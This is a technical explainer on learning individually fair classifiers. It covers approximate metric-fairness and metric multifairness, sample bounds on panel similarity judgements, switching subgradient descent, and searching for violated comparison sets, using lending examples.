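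Limiting the share of unfair pairs again limits how many people can be treated unfairly in comparison with many others. If more than a tenth of the population were each treated unfairly in comparison with more than a tenth of the population, more than 1% of pairs would be unfair. So with α = 0.01, at most 10% of people can be treated unfairly in comparison with over 10% of the population, and at most 2% in comparison with over half. As Rothblum and Yona note, single individuals and very small groups get no guarantee. Among 8,000 applicants, a bank could treat 40 unfairly in comparison with everybody else, because only about 1% of pairs include any of the 40.

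How well the condition protects larger groups depends on how common similar people are. Gohar and Cheng describe it as protecting every subgroup larger than α, and Rothblum and Yona claim much the same for groups well above that size, but this can fail when similar people are rare. Suppose the population consists of 100 equally common types of applicant, at distance 0 within a type and 1 across types. Let P contain half the people of every type, and suppose a bank refuses everyone in P and approves everyone else. A pair is treated unfairly only if both people are of the same type and one is refused while the other is approved, which is true of 0.5% of pairs. With α = 0.01 the bank passes, although it has refused half the population and approved people identical to them.

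The regulator can prevent this by setting α well below the share of similar pairs, which is 1% here. The bank would also fail metric multifairness if C included the set of pairs made up of a member of P and a non-member of the same type. For this, the files must record both type and membership of P, and the minimum size γ must be at most 0.5%. Neither fairness condition is reliable if its size parameter, α or γ, is large compared with the share of similar pairs.

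### Why exact fairness does not carry over from a sample

Rothblum and Yona give up on exact individual fairness even though they assume that the learner knows the whole metric. Their reason is that a classifier can be perfectly fair to everyone in the training data and unfair to people outside it. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of missing a group that makes up one in 10,000 of the population. If the sample misses the group, a classifier that discriminates against it can be perfectly fair on the sample.

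A learner with unlimited time and access to the metric could check each candidate classifier on every possible pair of people. Rothblum and Yona proved that no fast algorithm can replace this exhaustive check in general. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them.

In a simplified form of the construction, each person's file is a string of plus and minus signs, and the correct decision is the first sign. There are two possible metrics. Under the first, every person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0, for whom the opposite decision is correct, and is at distance 1 from everyone else. Under the second, nobody has a counterpart, so everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else. The learner gets a program that computes the distance between any two files, but the program uses a cryptographic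 function to hide whether counterparts exist.

If there are no counterparts, a classifier that reads off the first sign is perfectly fair and always correct. If there are counterparts, a fair classifier must give both members of each pair the same chance, so it errs half the time. A fast learner cannot tell the two metrics apart. It must either risk breaking the rule under the metric with counterparts or accept an error rate close to one half under both, even though a perfectly fair and accurate classifier exists under the metric without them.

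Approximate metric-fairness removes the dilemma because counterparts are a negligible share of all pairs, so reading off the first sign is acceptable under both metrics. Under the first metric, however, every applicant gets the opposite decision from somebody who is identical for the task. The metric in this proof is contrived, as Rothblum and Yona acknowledge, and exact fairness may be easier to learn for more natural metrics.

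Rothblum and Yona show that a classifier with few unfair pairs in a large enough sample will very probably have few in the population, so approximate fairness carries over from the sample. They pair off the people in the training data so that each appears in only one pair, which makes the pairs independent. The sample has to be larger when the learner chooses from a richer class of classifiers, because a flexible classifier can more easily be fair only to the people it was trained on.

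Another way to deal with unseen people is to verify the classifier on all possible inputs. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from neural networks that a verifier has proved individually fair over the entire input space. By comparison, ordinary training produced a classifier that was individually fair on only 25.6% of test cases in one dataset about law students, and on 96.8% in census data. But a verifier can only check a similarity rule that a program can evaluate on any two inputs, so this approach does not help when similarity depends on a panel's judgement.

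### Learning approximately fair classifiers

Finding the most accurate classifier with at most a given share of unfair pairs is a hard search problem. Averaging two acceptable classifiers can produce an unacceptable one. If each is unfair to a different 1% of pairs, their average may be unfair to 2%, though by only half as much. Standard convex optimisation methods require the average of any two acceptable candidates to be acceptable too.

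So Rothblum and Yona instead limit the average excess, the same quantity that strong metric multifairness uses. Averaging two linear rules gives a rule whose average excess is at most the larger of theirs. By Markov's inequality, a limit on the average excess also limits the share of unfair pairs. For example, if the average excess is at most 0.001, at most 2% of pairs can have an excess above 0.05.

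This gives an efficient algorithm for linear predictors, in which the chance of approval is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The substitution reduces accuracy somewhat. If the regulator allows 10% of pairs to be unfair with a slack of 0.1, the algorithm is guaranteed only to come close to the best linear rule whose unfair share and slack add up to 0.01, the product of the two allowances. It still comes close to or beats the best linear rule that satisfies individual fairness exactly.

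Linear predictors are often too gradual for a lender, because the chance of approval cannot rise steeply around a cutoff. Rothblum and Yona therefore extended the method to logistic predictors, which follow an S-shaped curve. With a steepness of L, the chance can rise from about 2% at 1/L below the cutoff to about 98% at 1/L above it. But the running time grows exponentially with L, so the method is efficient only for curves of limited steepness.

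Although Rothblum and Yona assume a fully known metric, their algorithm for linear rules uses distances only for the matched pairs in its sample. In principle, a panel could judge just those pairs, if its answers contained little noise. This fits the March 2018 finding that a bounded number of judgements is enough for strong metric multifairness when the rules are linear. Needing to know the metric is therefore less of an obstacle for simple scoring rules than the assumption suggests, but it remains an obstacle for a bank that wants to adjust individual applicants' scores freely.

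### A perfect classifier that ignores the metric

The stricter conditions can also make a classifier much less useful. Every individually fair classifier is metric multifair, so the best multifair classifier is at least as accurate as the best individually fair one. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the difference is as large as possible.

Suppose we split a large population at random into two equal groups, with people at distance 0 from others in their group and distance 2 from everyone in the other group. We then toss a separate coin for each person to decide whether they will repay. Individual fairness under this metric requires everyone in the same group to have the same score. About half the people in each group will repay, so whatever score the bank gives them, it makes the wrong decision about half the time.

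Suppose the bank scores every repayer 1 and every defaulter −1, making no mistakes. In any large set of pairs that the regulator chose before the random split, about half the pairs contain one repayer and one defaulter, and about half contain people from different halves. So the average score gap and the average distance are both about 1, and the residual is close to 0. If the set pairs one group of 100 people with another, chance typically moves each average by only about 0.01. In a large enough population, the perfect classifier therefore satisfies the inequality on every set in C at once, with a small tolerance.

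The same calculation shows how the bank achieves this. In a quarter of all pairs, the two people are identical under the metric but get opposite decisions, and in another quarter they are maximally different but get the same decision. These errors offset each other on every set in C because no set in C correlates with the metric. All of the gain in accuracy comes from treating identical people differently, so the example counts against metric multifairness as much as for it.

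The perfect classifier fails both of the stricter conditions. It treats a quarter of all pairs unfairly, so it fails approximate metric-fairness for any α below 0.25. Its average excess is 0.5, far above any reasonable limit under strong metric multifairness. If that limit were 0.001, the bank would have to make the wrong decision at least 49.9% of the time.

The example is extreme, since real repayment is partly predictable and a sensible metric has some connection with it. In a realistic case, some sets in C would be likely to contain mostly similar pairs, and the bank would have to treat those pairs more evenly. If a person's half can be determined from the files, the regulator could also add two sets to C, one for pairs within each half. The average distance between the pairs in each set is 0, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the average score gap within each half could be at most 0.1. The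 bank's error rate would then rise from zero to at least 45%.

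## Learning a fair classifier from a sample of similarity judgements

A bank can train a metric multifair classifier knowing only the metric's average distance on each comparison set in C. With a million comparison sets, it needs a million averages, whether it has 8,000 applicants or 8 million.

To train its classifier, the bank uses only the average of a panel's answers on each set in C. Two panels that disagree about almost every pair of applicants would therefore produce the same classifier if their averages matched on every set. The bank never has to predict the distance between a pair that nobody has judged, and it doesn't need a formula for the metric. This is why Kim and colleagues can allow any metric, including one that depends on facts missing from the applicants' files.

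The bank estimates the average distances by drawing pairs at random and asking the panel about each one. Its estimate for a set S is the mean of the answers for the sampled pairs in S. Each answer counts towards every set that contains the pair, so one answer about Ana and Ben can help to estimate thousands of averages. The bank can tell from the files which sets contain a pair, so the panel never has to see the list of sets.

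*Average Individual Fairness* describes the panel as an oracle that gives unbiased estimates of each distance. Random errors cancel out in the averages, but a bias shared by all the panellists does not. If they all overstate the distance between newcomers and long-standing customers by 0.1, the bank's treatment of the two groups may differ by an extra 0.1, however many pairs the panel judges.

### How many judgements the panel must make

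Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often the mean of a random sample strays far from the true mean. Suppose m of the judged pairs belong to S, and every answer lies between 0 and 2. Then

Pr[the estimate for S is off by more than ε] ≤ 2·exp(−mε²/2).

The bank needs all of its estimates to be accurate at the same time. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, which statisticians call the union bound. For |C| sets, that sum is at most 2|C|·exp(−mε²/2). It stays below a chosen failure probability δ if

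m ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(2|C|/δ).

With a million sets, a failure probability of 0.05 and an accuracy of 0.1, the logarithm is ln(40,000,000), or about 17.5, and 2/ε² is 200, so each set needs about 3,500 judged pairs. A single set would need about 740. The number of pairs per set grows less than fivefold because the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

A random pair falls into the smallest permissible set with probability γ. To get m pairs in that set, the panel has to judge about m/γ pairs in total:

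total judgements ≈ 2·ln(2|C|/δ)/(γε²).

With γ = 0.05, that is 3,500/0.05 = 70,000 pairs. Some sets will get slightly fewer than 3,500 by chance, but averaging Hoeffding's bound over the possible counts raises the total only to about 70,200. Kim and colleagues use a cruder argument for this step, which adds a logarithmic factor. They state the result as log(|C|/δ)/(γτ²), up to constants and logarithmic factors. Putting numbers into their printed proof gives a quarter of the figures here, because it uses the form of Hoeffding's inequality for distances between 0 and 1.

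Their learning algorithm needs estimates accurate to τ/5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the accuracy therefore has to be 0.02, five times finer than in the calculation above, and the number of judgements rises by a factor of 25, to about 1.75 million. The other parameters matter less, except for the minimum size of a set:

| Sets in C | Tolerance τ | Minimum size γ | Failure probability δ | Pairs per set | Total judgements |
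|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 87,500 | 1.75 million |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 157,000 | 3.1 million |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 107,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 87,500 | 8.75 million |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 350,000 | 7 million |

At one minute per pair, 1.75 million judgements would take about 15 working years. That is a lot of work for a panel of experts, but judging all the pairs among 8,000 applicants would take 270 years. The number of applicants does not appear in the formula, so 1.75 million judgements would still be enough for eight million applicants, who form 32 trillion pairs.

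These are worst-case bounds. Hoeffding's inequality allows for sets in which half the answers are 0 and half are 2, the widest possible spread. If the answers within each set have a standard deviation of only 0.4, Bernstein's inequality, which takes the spread into account, gives about 15,200 pairs per set and 300,000 judgements in total. The union bound is also pessimistic because it adds up the sets' failure probabilities as if no two estimates ever failed together. Many sets in a rich collection are nearly identical, such as "two tenants over 40" and "two tenants over 41", so an unlucky sample would throw off both estimates.

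### Training one step at a time

Once it has the averages, the bank can look for the scoring function with the lowest loss that satisfies the fairness condition. Kim and colleagues restrict the search to linear scores,

f_w(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n·x_n,

where x₁ to x_n are an applicant's features and each weight lies between −B and B. They scale the features so that the absolute values for any applicant add up to at most 1. The bank then has to solve this problem:

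minimise E L(f_w(x), y), subject to R_S(w) ≤ τ for every S in C.

L is the loss function and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the applicant repaid and −1 if not. R_S(w) is the residual of S under the weights w.

The difficulty is that the problem has a million constraints. Kim and colleagues use a method called switching subgradient descent, based on work by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, which deals with at most one constraint at a time. Starting from any permissible weights, such as zero for every feature, the algorithm repeats these steps:

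1. Estimate the residual of every set in C under the current weights.
2. If some set has an estimated residual above 4τ/5, change the weights slightly to narrow the score gaps on that set.
3. If no set does, save the current weights, then change them slightly to reduce the loss.

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the average of all the weights that it saved.

In the first step, the bank can estimate the average score gap on each set without the panel, since it can score as many pairs as it likes. The average distances don't change between rounds, so the bank estimates them once and stores them.

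The changes in the second and third steps follow a subgradient, which is a slope generalised to functions with corners, such as an absolute value. Suppose the residual is too large for the set of pairs of one woman and one man, and the algorithm draws Ana and Ben from that set. Ana has the higher score, and her income feature is 0.05 while Ben's is 0.01. A larger weight on income would widen the gap between their scores, so the algorithm lowers that weight in proportion to the difference of 0.04. With 20 features and a tolerance of 0.1, the step size in the proof is 0.00125, so the weight falls by 0.00005. If Ben had the higher score, the weight would rise by the same amount. The algorithm updates the other 19 weights in the same way, and resets any weight that moves beyond B or −B to that limit.

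This calculation does not use the distance between Ana and Ben, because changing the weights does not change how similar they are. The panel's judgements determine which sets need correction, but the correction depends only on features and scores.

### Why the average of fair rules is fair

The algorithm saves weights only in rounds when no estimated residual exceeds 4τ/5. The estimates are accurate to τ/5, so the rule defined by any saved weights has true residuals of at most τ on every set and is therefore metric multifair. The average of these rules is also metric multifair because the fairness constraints are convex.

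Suppose one saved rule gives Ana 0.6 and Ben 0.2, and another gives Ana 0.1 and Ben 0.3. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. With linear scores, averaging the weights also averages the scores, so the combined rule gives Ana 0.35 and Ben 0.25, a gap of only 0.1. If both rules had scored Ana higher, the new gap would have equalled the average of the two gaps. It can never exceed that average, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel. This holds for every pair, and therefore for the average gap on every set. The distances are the same under all the rules, so the residuals of the combined rule are at most τ.

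This proof uses estimates accurate to τ/5 for convenience. A bank with a solver that finds exact solutions could instead estimate every distance to within τ/2 and require the average score gap on each set to be at most the estimated distance plus τ/2. Any solution would then be metric multifair with tolerance τ, and the requirement would not exclude any rule that is multifair with zero tolerance. In the example with a million sets, this would reduce the number of judgements from 1.75 million to about 280,000.

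### How close the loss comes to the best possible

Constant scores would also satisfy the fairness requirement, so the algorithm needs a guarantee about its loss as well. Kim and colleagues compare its loss with that of w*, the linear rule with the lowest loss among those that satisfy metric multifairness with zero tolerance. The algorithm never identifies w*, so the proof uses duality to derive a lower bound on the loss of w*.

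Give every comparison set S a price λ_S, which must be zero or more, and consider the sum

L(w) + Σ λ_S·R_S(w),

where L(w) is the expected loss. Let D(λ) be the lowest value of this sum over all permissible weights. At w*, every residual is zero or negative, so the sum is at most L(w*). D(λ) can be no higher than that, whatever the prices. If the bank's own rule has a loss close to D(λ) for some choice of prices, its loss must also be close to L(w*), or below it.

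Kim and colleagues set each set's multiplier in proportion to the number of times the algorithm stepped against that set. To show that these multipliers work, they track the squared distance between the current weights and a fixed alternative. The argument is easiest to follow when that alternative is w*.

When the algorithm takes a step to reduce the residual on a set, that set's true residual is at least 3τ/5 (the threshold of 4τ/5 minus the estimation error), while the residual of w* on the same set is at most zero. Because the residual is convex, a small step that reduces it also moves the weights closer to w*. With Kim and colleagues' step size, each step reduces half the squared distance to w* by at least τ²/(10M²) on average, where M is an upper bound on the length of the residual's subgradient.

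Suppose the average loss of the saved rules were more than 3Gτ/(5M) above the loss of w*, where G is the corresponding limit for the loss function. Then the steps that reduce the loss would also bring the weights closer to w*, by at least as much on average. But half the squared distance starts at no more than 2B²n and cannot become negative. After more than 20M²B²n/τ² steps, the total reduction would exceed the starting amount, which is impossible. So by that point the average loss of the saved rules is at most 3Gτ/(5M) above the loss of w*. The loss function is also convex, so the loss of the combined rule is no higher than this average.

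Suppose the loss is |f(x) − y|, which is twice the chance that the bank's lottery makes the wrong decision. With the features scaled as above, G is half of M, so the excess loss is at most 0.3τ. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore adds at most 0.03 to the loss, or 1.5 percentage points to the error rate. If the bank counts lending to a defaulter as 4.6 times as costly as refusing someone who would have repaid, the limit on the excess loss is also 4.6 times as large.

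Theorem 2 of the paper combines the two guarantees. If C is γ-large, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns a linear rule that is metric multifair with tolerance τ and whose loss exceeds that of w* by at most a constant times τ. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the algorithm uses log(|C|/δ)/(γτ²) similarity judgements and takes B²n²/τ² steps. Each step uses at most one labelled example (an applicant whose outcome the bank knows).

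The best individually fair linear rule can do no better than w*, so the theorem also guarantees a loss at most slightly above that rule's. It doesn't guarantee a loss close to that of the best rule that makes full use of the tolerance, which could be considerably more accurate when small differences in treatment are worth a lot to the bank.

The constants in the number of steps are large. With 20 features, weights between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the argument above needs 3.2 million steps if the algorithm knows every subgradient exactly. Estimating subgradients from single pairs and single applicants introduces random errors. With these errors, the full bound for a 95% guarantee is about 1.2 billion steps. No bank has a billion applicants with known outcomes, so the algorithm would have to reuse records, and the guarantee would then apply to the loss on those records. Like the bounds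 on the number of judgements, this one assumes the worst case, and a bank could stop much earlier if the loss had levelled off.

The time per step is a more serious obstacle. Checking the residuals one by one takes time proportional to the number of sets, so a collection of billions of billions of conjunctions requires a faster way to find a violated set.

### Why the scores are linear

A NeurIPS reviewer of Kim and colleagues' paper called the restriction to linear functions "rather restrictive" and pointed out that the constraints might not be convex for other kinds of function. For example, suppose each applicant has one feature x, and the score is (1 − w²)·x. Both w = 1 and w = −1 give everybody a score of 0, which is fair. Their average, w = 0, gives each applicant a score of x, which may be very unfair. Neural networks have the same problem, because their scores depend on the weights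 in complicated ways.

A bank could still train several fair neural networks and average the scores themselves for each applicant. The averaged scores would satisfy the condition for the same reason as Ana and Ben's combined rule. But the bank would first have to find fair networks with a low loss, and the convergence proof does not guarantee that training will find them. The proof relies on each step moving the weights towards w*, which may not happen when the residual or the loss is not convex.

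Kim and colleagues suggest adding polynomial features to make linear scores more flexible. For example, the product of income and age can be a feature with its own weight. Twenty yes-or-no features have 190 pairwise products, for a total of 210 features. The score is still linear in the weights, so the proof still applies. The bound on the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of features, here by a factor of about 110. The panel doesn't need to make more judgements, because the number required depends on the comparison sets and not on the form of the score.

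A bank can also allow larger weights, so scores change more steeply. Some weighted sums will then fall outside the range from −1 to 1, and the bank has to replace them with the nearest limit. This never widens the gap between two people's scores, so it can't make a fair rule unfair.

Restricting the classifier to linear rules also helps the result apply to people outside the training data. A rule with few weights cannot be tailored to individual applicants, so its loss on a large sample is a good estimate of its loss on new applicants.

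### Adjusting the scores of an existing model

If the bank only has to decide about a fixed list of people, it doesn't need a linear rule. Kim and colleagues describe a post-processing version of their method that takes the scores of an existing model and looks for the fair scores closest to them, measured by the sum of squared changes. Each person's score is a separate variable, so the existing model can be of any kind, and the bank doesn't need its training data.

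Suppose a comparison set contains two pairs, both at distance 0.2, and the tolerance is 0. The existing model gives the first pair scores of 0.8 and −0.2, and the second pair 0.5 and 0.5. The average gap between scores is 0.5, so the bank has to reduce it by 0.3 to match the average distance of 0.2.

| | Existing scores | Closest metric multifair scores | Closest individually fair scores |
|---|---|---|---|
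| First pair | 0.8 and −0.2 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Second pair | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Average gap | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The gaps of the two pairs can add up to at most 0.4, and the second pair has no gap, so the first pair's gap can be 0.4. The smallest change that reduces it from 1 to 0.4 moves both scores by 0.3. In the bank's lottery, these two applicants' chances of approval change from 90% and 40% to 75% and 55%. Their gap is still twice what their distance justifies. Individual fairness would limit it to 0.2 regardless of the second pair, and their chances would be 70% and 60%.

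With a tolerance of 0.1, switching subgradient descent would approach a similar result. It would start all four people's scores at zero and move them towards the ideal ones until the average gap passed 0.28, which is the average distance plus 4τ/5. It would then alternate between narrowing the first pair's gap and reducing the loss. With small enough steps, the averaged scores would settle near 0.58 and 0.02 for the first pair and 0.5 for each person in the second.

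The squared change penalizes raising and lowering a score equally, which may not suit a lender. The person who started at −0.2 is probably a poor risk, and the adjustment raises their chance of a loan from 40% to 55%. A bank that worries more about defaults than missed customers would rather raise this person's score less and lower the other person's further. The March 2018 version of the paper allows the bank to do this by replacing the squared change with its own convex loss function.

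Kim and colleagues suggest that post-processing could also be used when the people who design a policy have no interest in fairness. An advertising platform could let the steakhouse's owners name the people they want to reach, then adjust each person's chance of seeing the advertisement before showing it. The platform would hold the metric and the comparison sets, so it would not have to trust the owners to act fairly.

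Post-processing guarantees fairness only for the people on the list. A linear rule can score a new applicant, but with post-processing the bank would have to run the procedure again with her included. In return, the bank gives up less accuracy on the list. Kim and colleagues point out that freely chosen scores can always match or beat the accuracy, on a given list, of scores that have to follow a simple rule.

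That comparison assumes that the bank minimises the same loss in both cases. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether post-processing came with any formal guarantee, since earlier research had shown that it can be far from optimal when the goal is equalized error rates. Theorem 2 still applies, with each person's score as a weight, but it only guarantees scores close to the best adjustment of the existing model's output. If that model gave all newcomers the same score because it ignored their savings, staying close to its scores would not recover the missing information, though training a new classifier might.

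### A method without experiments

Kim and colleagues report no experiments, and all four NeurIPS reviewers asked for some. One praised the work but called the lack of empirical results its main weakness. If the model was still too unrealistic for practical use, this reviewer wanted Kim and colleagues to say so and explain what was missing, such as better algorithms or a particular kind of data. Another thought it crucial to test the method on real datasets, even if that meant using heuristics for the computationally hard parts.

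A third reviewer asked how the guarantee for individual pairs works out in practice. A small average gap might come from strict fairness for a fixed share of pairs and none for the rest, or from slightly weaker fairness for almost all pairs. Proposition 1 allows both, so only data could show which occurs. The reviewer also asked whether a bank would need about 100 judgements or about 1,000.

By the worst-case bound, even 1,000 judgements would be far too few for a large collection of comparison sets. A set of the minimum size, 5% of all pairs, would contain about 50 of the judged pairs, and with a million sets the estimates would be guaranteed accurate only to within 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 2. The algorithm would then need a tolerance of about 4.2, more than twice the largest possible score gap, so any classifier would satisfy the condition. A small trial is more realistic. About 13,400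 judgements would be enough for 20 comparison sets that each contain at least a tenth of all pairs, with a tolerance of 0.2 and an exact solver. One person judging one pair a minute could make them in less than six weeks.

In the published version, Kim and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and call tests with various metrics and collections an exciting direction for research. Eight years later, nobody appears to have published such a test. Gohar and Cheng's survey lists the method among those that use auditing to correct a model, alongside methods for subgroup fairness and multicalibration.

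The closest thing to an implementation uses a variant of the algorithm with a different fairness condition. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) tested a later variant of the switching method by training a small neural network on American census data to predict which of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraint required the average loss to be nearly the same for white and non-white people, so the experiment involved two groups and no similarity metric.

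Of the methods compared, the switching method satisfied the constraint best but reduced the loss least. Its predictions were wrong for 21.2% of people outside the training data, against 20.9% for an unconstrained network. It did not make the two groups' rates of positive predictions more equal. Inequality measured 0.103, compared with 0.098 for the unconstrained network, which is unsurprising because the constraint concerns a different quantity. In a second experiment, with five groups by marital status in Virginia, the switching method and two other constrained methods all reduced the loss while staying within the limits.

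These results suggest that switching between improving fairness and reducing loss can work for a neural network with a few constraints. They are weak evidence that it would work with a million sets of pairs, where correcting one set may create violations on many others. Kliachkin and colleagues also state that no existing algorithm has guarantees for constrained training in the general case, where neither the loss nor the constraints are convex or smooth. The variant they used returns one of its saved networks at random, whereas the 2018 algorithm averages the weights.

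Experiments with similarity judgements have mostly tried to learn the metric itself, which Kim and colleagues set out to avoid. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) collected people's judgements about defendants' risk of reoffending and compared several ways of learning a metric from them. The methods predicted the ratings about equally well but differed in how consistently they ordered unseen groups of three. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* estimates a metric, trains classifiers to be individually fair under the estimate, and finds that they are also fair under the true metric. A dataset with a known true metric would also suit a first test of metric multifairness, because an experimenter could hide most of the distances from the algorithm and then use them to check every comparison set.

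## Finding violated comparisons, and the limits proved in 2018

Each step of the 2018 learning algorithm starts by looking for a comparison set on which the current scores are unfair. A rich collection has too many sets to check one at a time, so the method is practical only with a faster search. Kim and colleagues showed that a standard kind of learning algorithm can do this search. They also proved that no method is fast for every collection.

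### Checking a set that somebody names

A complaint about one particular set of pairs is easy to check. Suppose a tenants' association claims that the bank treats tenants too differently from similar homeowners. A regulator can test this by comparing the average score gap across those tenant-homeowner pairs with the average distance between them. The regulator can compute the score gap from the bank's scores, so the panel only has to supply the average distance.

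For a single set, the earlier bound requires about 740 judged pairs to estimate the average distance to within 0.1. If the tolerance τ is 0.1, that many pairs is enough to prove a violation whenever the true residual is at least 0.3. At a minute per pair, the panel would need less than two working days. If the panel has to draw its pairs at random from all applicants, it needs about 14,800 judgements for a set that contains 5% of pairs.

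Kim and colleagues call a violated set a witness of discrimination. A regulator can check it without repeating the search that found it. But the panel should judge new pairs after the accuser has named the set, because the worst-looking of a million sets in an old sample may well look unfair by chance.

Fairness has no equally short certificate, because every set in C has to pass.

### Searching the whole collection

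Twenty yes-or-no features per person give about 12 billion billion conjunctions. If they were all large enough to count, the panel would need about 4.8 million judgements by the earlier worst-case bound, less than three times as many as for a million sets. But a computer that checked a billion sets per second would need almost 400 years for each step of the algorithm. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes the same contrast in learning generally, where the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, but finding a rule that fits the examples can be very hard.

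The minimum size γ sometimes keeps the number of sets manageable. If the 40 features in a pair of files are independent and evenly split, a conjunction of five conditions contains about 3% of pairs. With γ at 0.05, only the 1.5 million conjunctions of up to four conditions are large enough. Features in real files are less evenly split. Most applicants have never been bankrupt, never missed a rent payment and never changed their name. If each of 40 such conditions holds for 99% of pairs, then all 40 hold together for at least 60% of pairs, so each of the roughly one trillion possible selections of these conditions defines a large enough set.

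### Turning the search into a learning problem

Give every pair a label equal to its score gap minus its distance:

v(x, x′) = |f(x) − f(x′)| − d(x, x′).

A positive label means a pair's scores differ by more than the two people do. The residual of a set is the average label of its pairs, so finding a violated comparison means finding a set in C with a high average label.

Now write each comparison set S as a function c_S that equals 1 for pairs in the set and −1 for all other pairs. Its correlation with the labels is the average of c_S·v over all pairs. Let ρ be the average label over all pairs, and R_S the residual of S. Then

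E[c_S·v] = 2·Pr(S)·R_S − ρ,

where Pr(S) is the share of pairs in S. The constant ρ is the same for every set, so the set with the highest correlation is the one with the highest product of size and residual.

The bank that gave everyone in group P a score of 0.4 and everyone in group Q a score of −0.4 shows how this works. If the panel draws pairs only from P × Q, then ρ is −0.016, and the correlations are:

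| Set | Share of pairs | Residual | Correlation with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally qualified pairs | 32% | 0.8 | 0.528 |
| Qualified P with qualified Q | 16% | 0.8 | 0.272 |
| All of P × Q | 100% | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| Qualified P with unqualified Q | 64% | −0.4 | −0.496 |

If some set in C has a residual above τ and contains at least a share γ of pairs, its correlation is more than 2γτ − ρ. An agnostic learner finds a rule that correlates with given labels nearly as well as the best rule in a class, without assuming that any rule fits perfectly. When run on these labels with accuracy γτ, it must return a rule h with correlation at least γτ − ρ.

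The learner's answer h(x, x′) may be any number from −1 to 1, so the bank turns it into a weight, (h(x, x′) + 1)/2, between 0 and 1. This makes h a comparison set to which pairs can belong partially. The weighted average of the labels is then

E[((h + 1)/2)·v] = (E[h·v] + ρ)/2 ≥ γτ/2,

which is positive. The bank adjusts its scoring rule to narrow the score gaps on the weighted pairs, exactly as it would for an ordinary violated set. If the learner's answer falls short of γτ/2, the bank can conclude that no set in C has a residual above τ, and it takes a step to reduce the loss instead.

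The label for each pair the panel judges uses the panel's answer in place of the true distance. Because these answers are unbiased, their errors don't change the correlations on average.

The learner has to be very accurate. With γ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, it must come within 0.005 of the best correlation. The violation it finds may also be as small as γτ/2, so a step may make much less progress. Kim and colleagues put the guaranteed progress per step on the order of γ²τ², which is 1/400 of τ² when γ is 0.05.

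The panel may also have to make more judgements. In the March 2018 version of the paper, the bound on judgements includes the learner's own sample size multiplied by 1/(γτ²) for linear scores, or by 2,000 with these values. A learner that needs 100,000 labelled pairs would bring the total to 200 million judgements, although 8,000 applicants form only 32 million pairs. Reusing one sample at every step would avoid most of these judgements, provided that H, the class from which the learner draws its answers, is small enough for one sample to give accurate averages for every rule in it.

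### When the learner answers from a larger class

Theorem 3 of the paper combines the search with switching subgradient descent. Suppose C is γ-large and has an efficient agnostic learner that answers from H. Then the bank can efficiently learn a linear rule that is metric multifair on C with tolerance τ. Its loss is at most a constant times τ above that of the best linear rule that is multifair on H with zero tolerance.

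The rule is guaranteed to be fair on the comparisons in C, but its loss is measured against the best rule that is fair on H. The proof that the loss converges relies on each fairness step moving the weights towards the best fair rule, which happens only if that rule has no positive residual on the comparison being corrected. The best rule for C may have a positive residual on a comparison that is in H but not in C, and correcting that comparison could move the weights away from the rule. The best rule for H has no positive residual on any comparison the learner can return, so the proof works for that rule.

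If H is much richer than C, the bank may give up accuracy to satisfy comparisons that the regulator never asked for. The best individually fair linear rule satisfies the condition on every possible comparison, so however rich H is, the bank's loss is at most slightly above that rule's.

A proper learner returns only sets from C, so the regulator's own collection remains the benchmark and the returned sets can serve as certificates. An improper learner may return a complicated polynomial on which the scores are unfair even though every set in C passes. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives the first efficient proper learners for rules that combine several halfspaces, where a halfspace selects the cases whose weighted sum of features exceeds a cutoff. These learners require the features to follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

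### Where fast learners exist

Kim and colleagues could point to few fast agnostic learners. Their example was for small decision trees, and it requires that features be uniformly distributed and that the learner can choose which pairs the panel judges. Neither condition suits a bank well, because applicants' features are not uniformly distributed and a learner that chooses its own pairs may include applicants who don't exist, such as a 19-year-old pensioner.

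Conjunctions are easy to learn from perfect labels. Servedio describes the standard method, which starts with every possible condition and deletes each one that some positive example fails to meet. A single wrongly labelled example can delete a condition that belongs in the rule, so the method breaks down when labels are noisy. The labels in the fairness problem are always noisy, because even a badly violated set usually contains some pairs with slack, and some pairs outside the set have an excess.

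The problem is much harder without perfect labels. Servedio notes that an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions would also give an efficient method for learning any "or" of conjunctions from clean labels, a method theorists have looked for since 1984. For years, the fastest known agnostic learner took about 2^√n time for n features. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*, reduced the exponent to about the cube root of n. For 1,000 features, the exponent drops from about 32 to 10, ignoring logarithmic factors that could be large.

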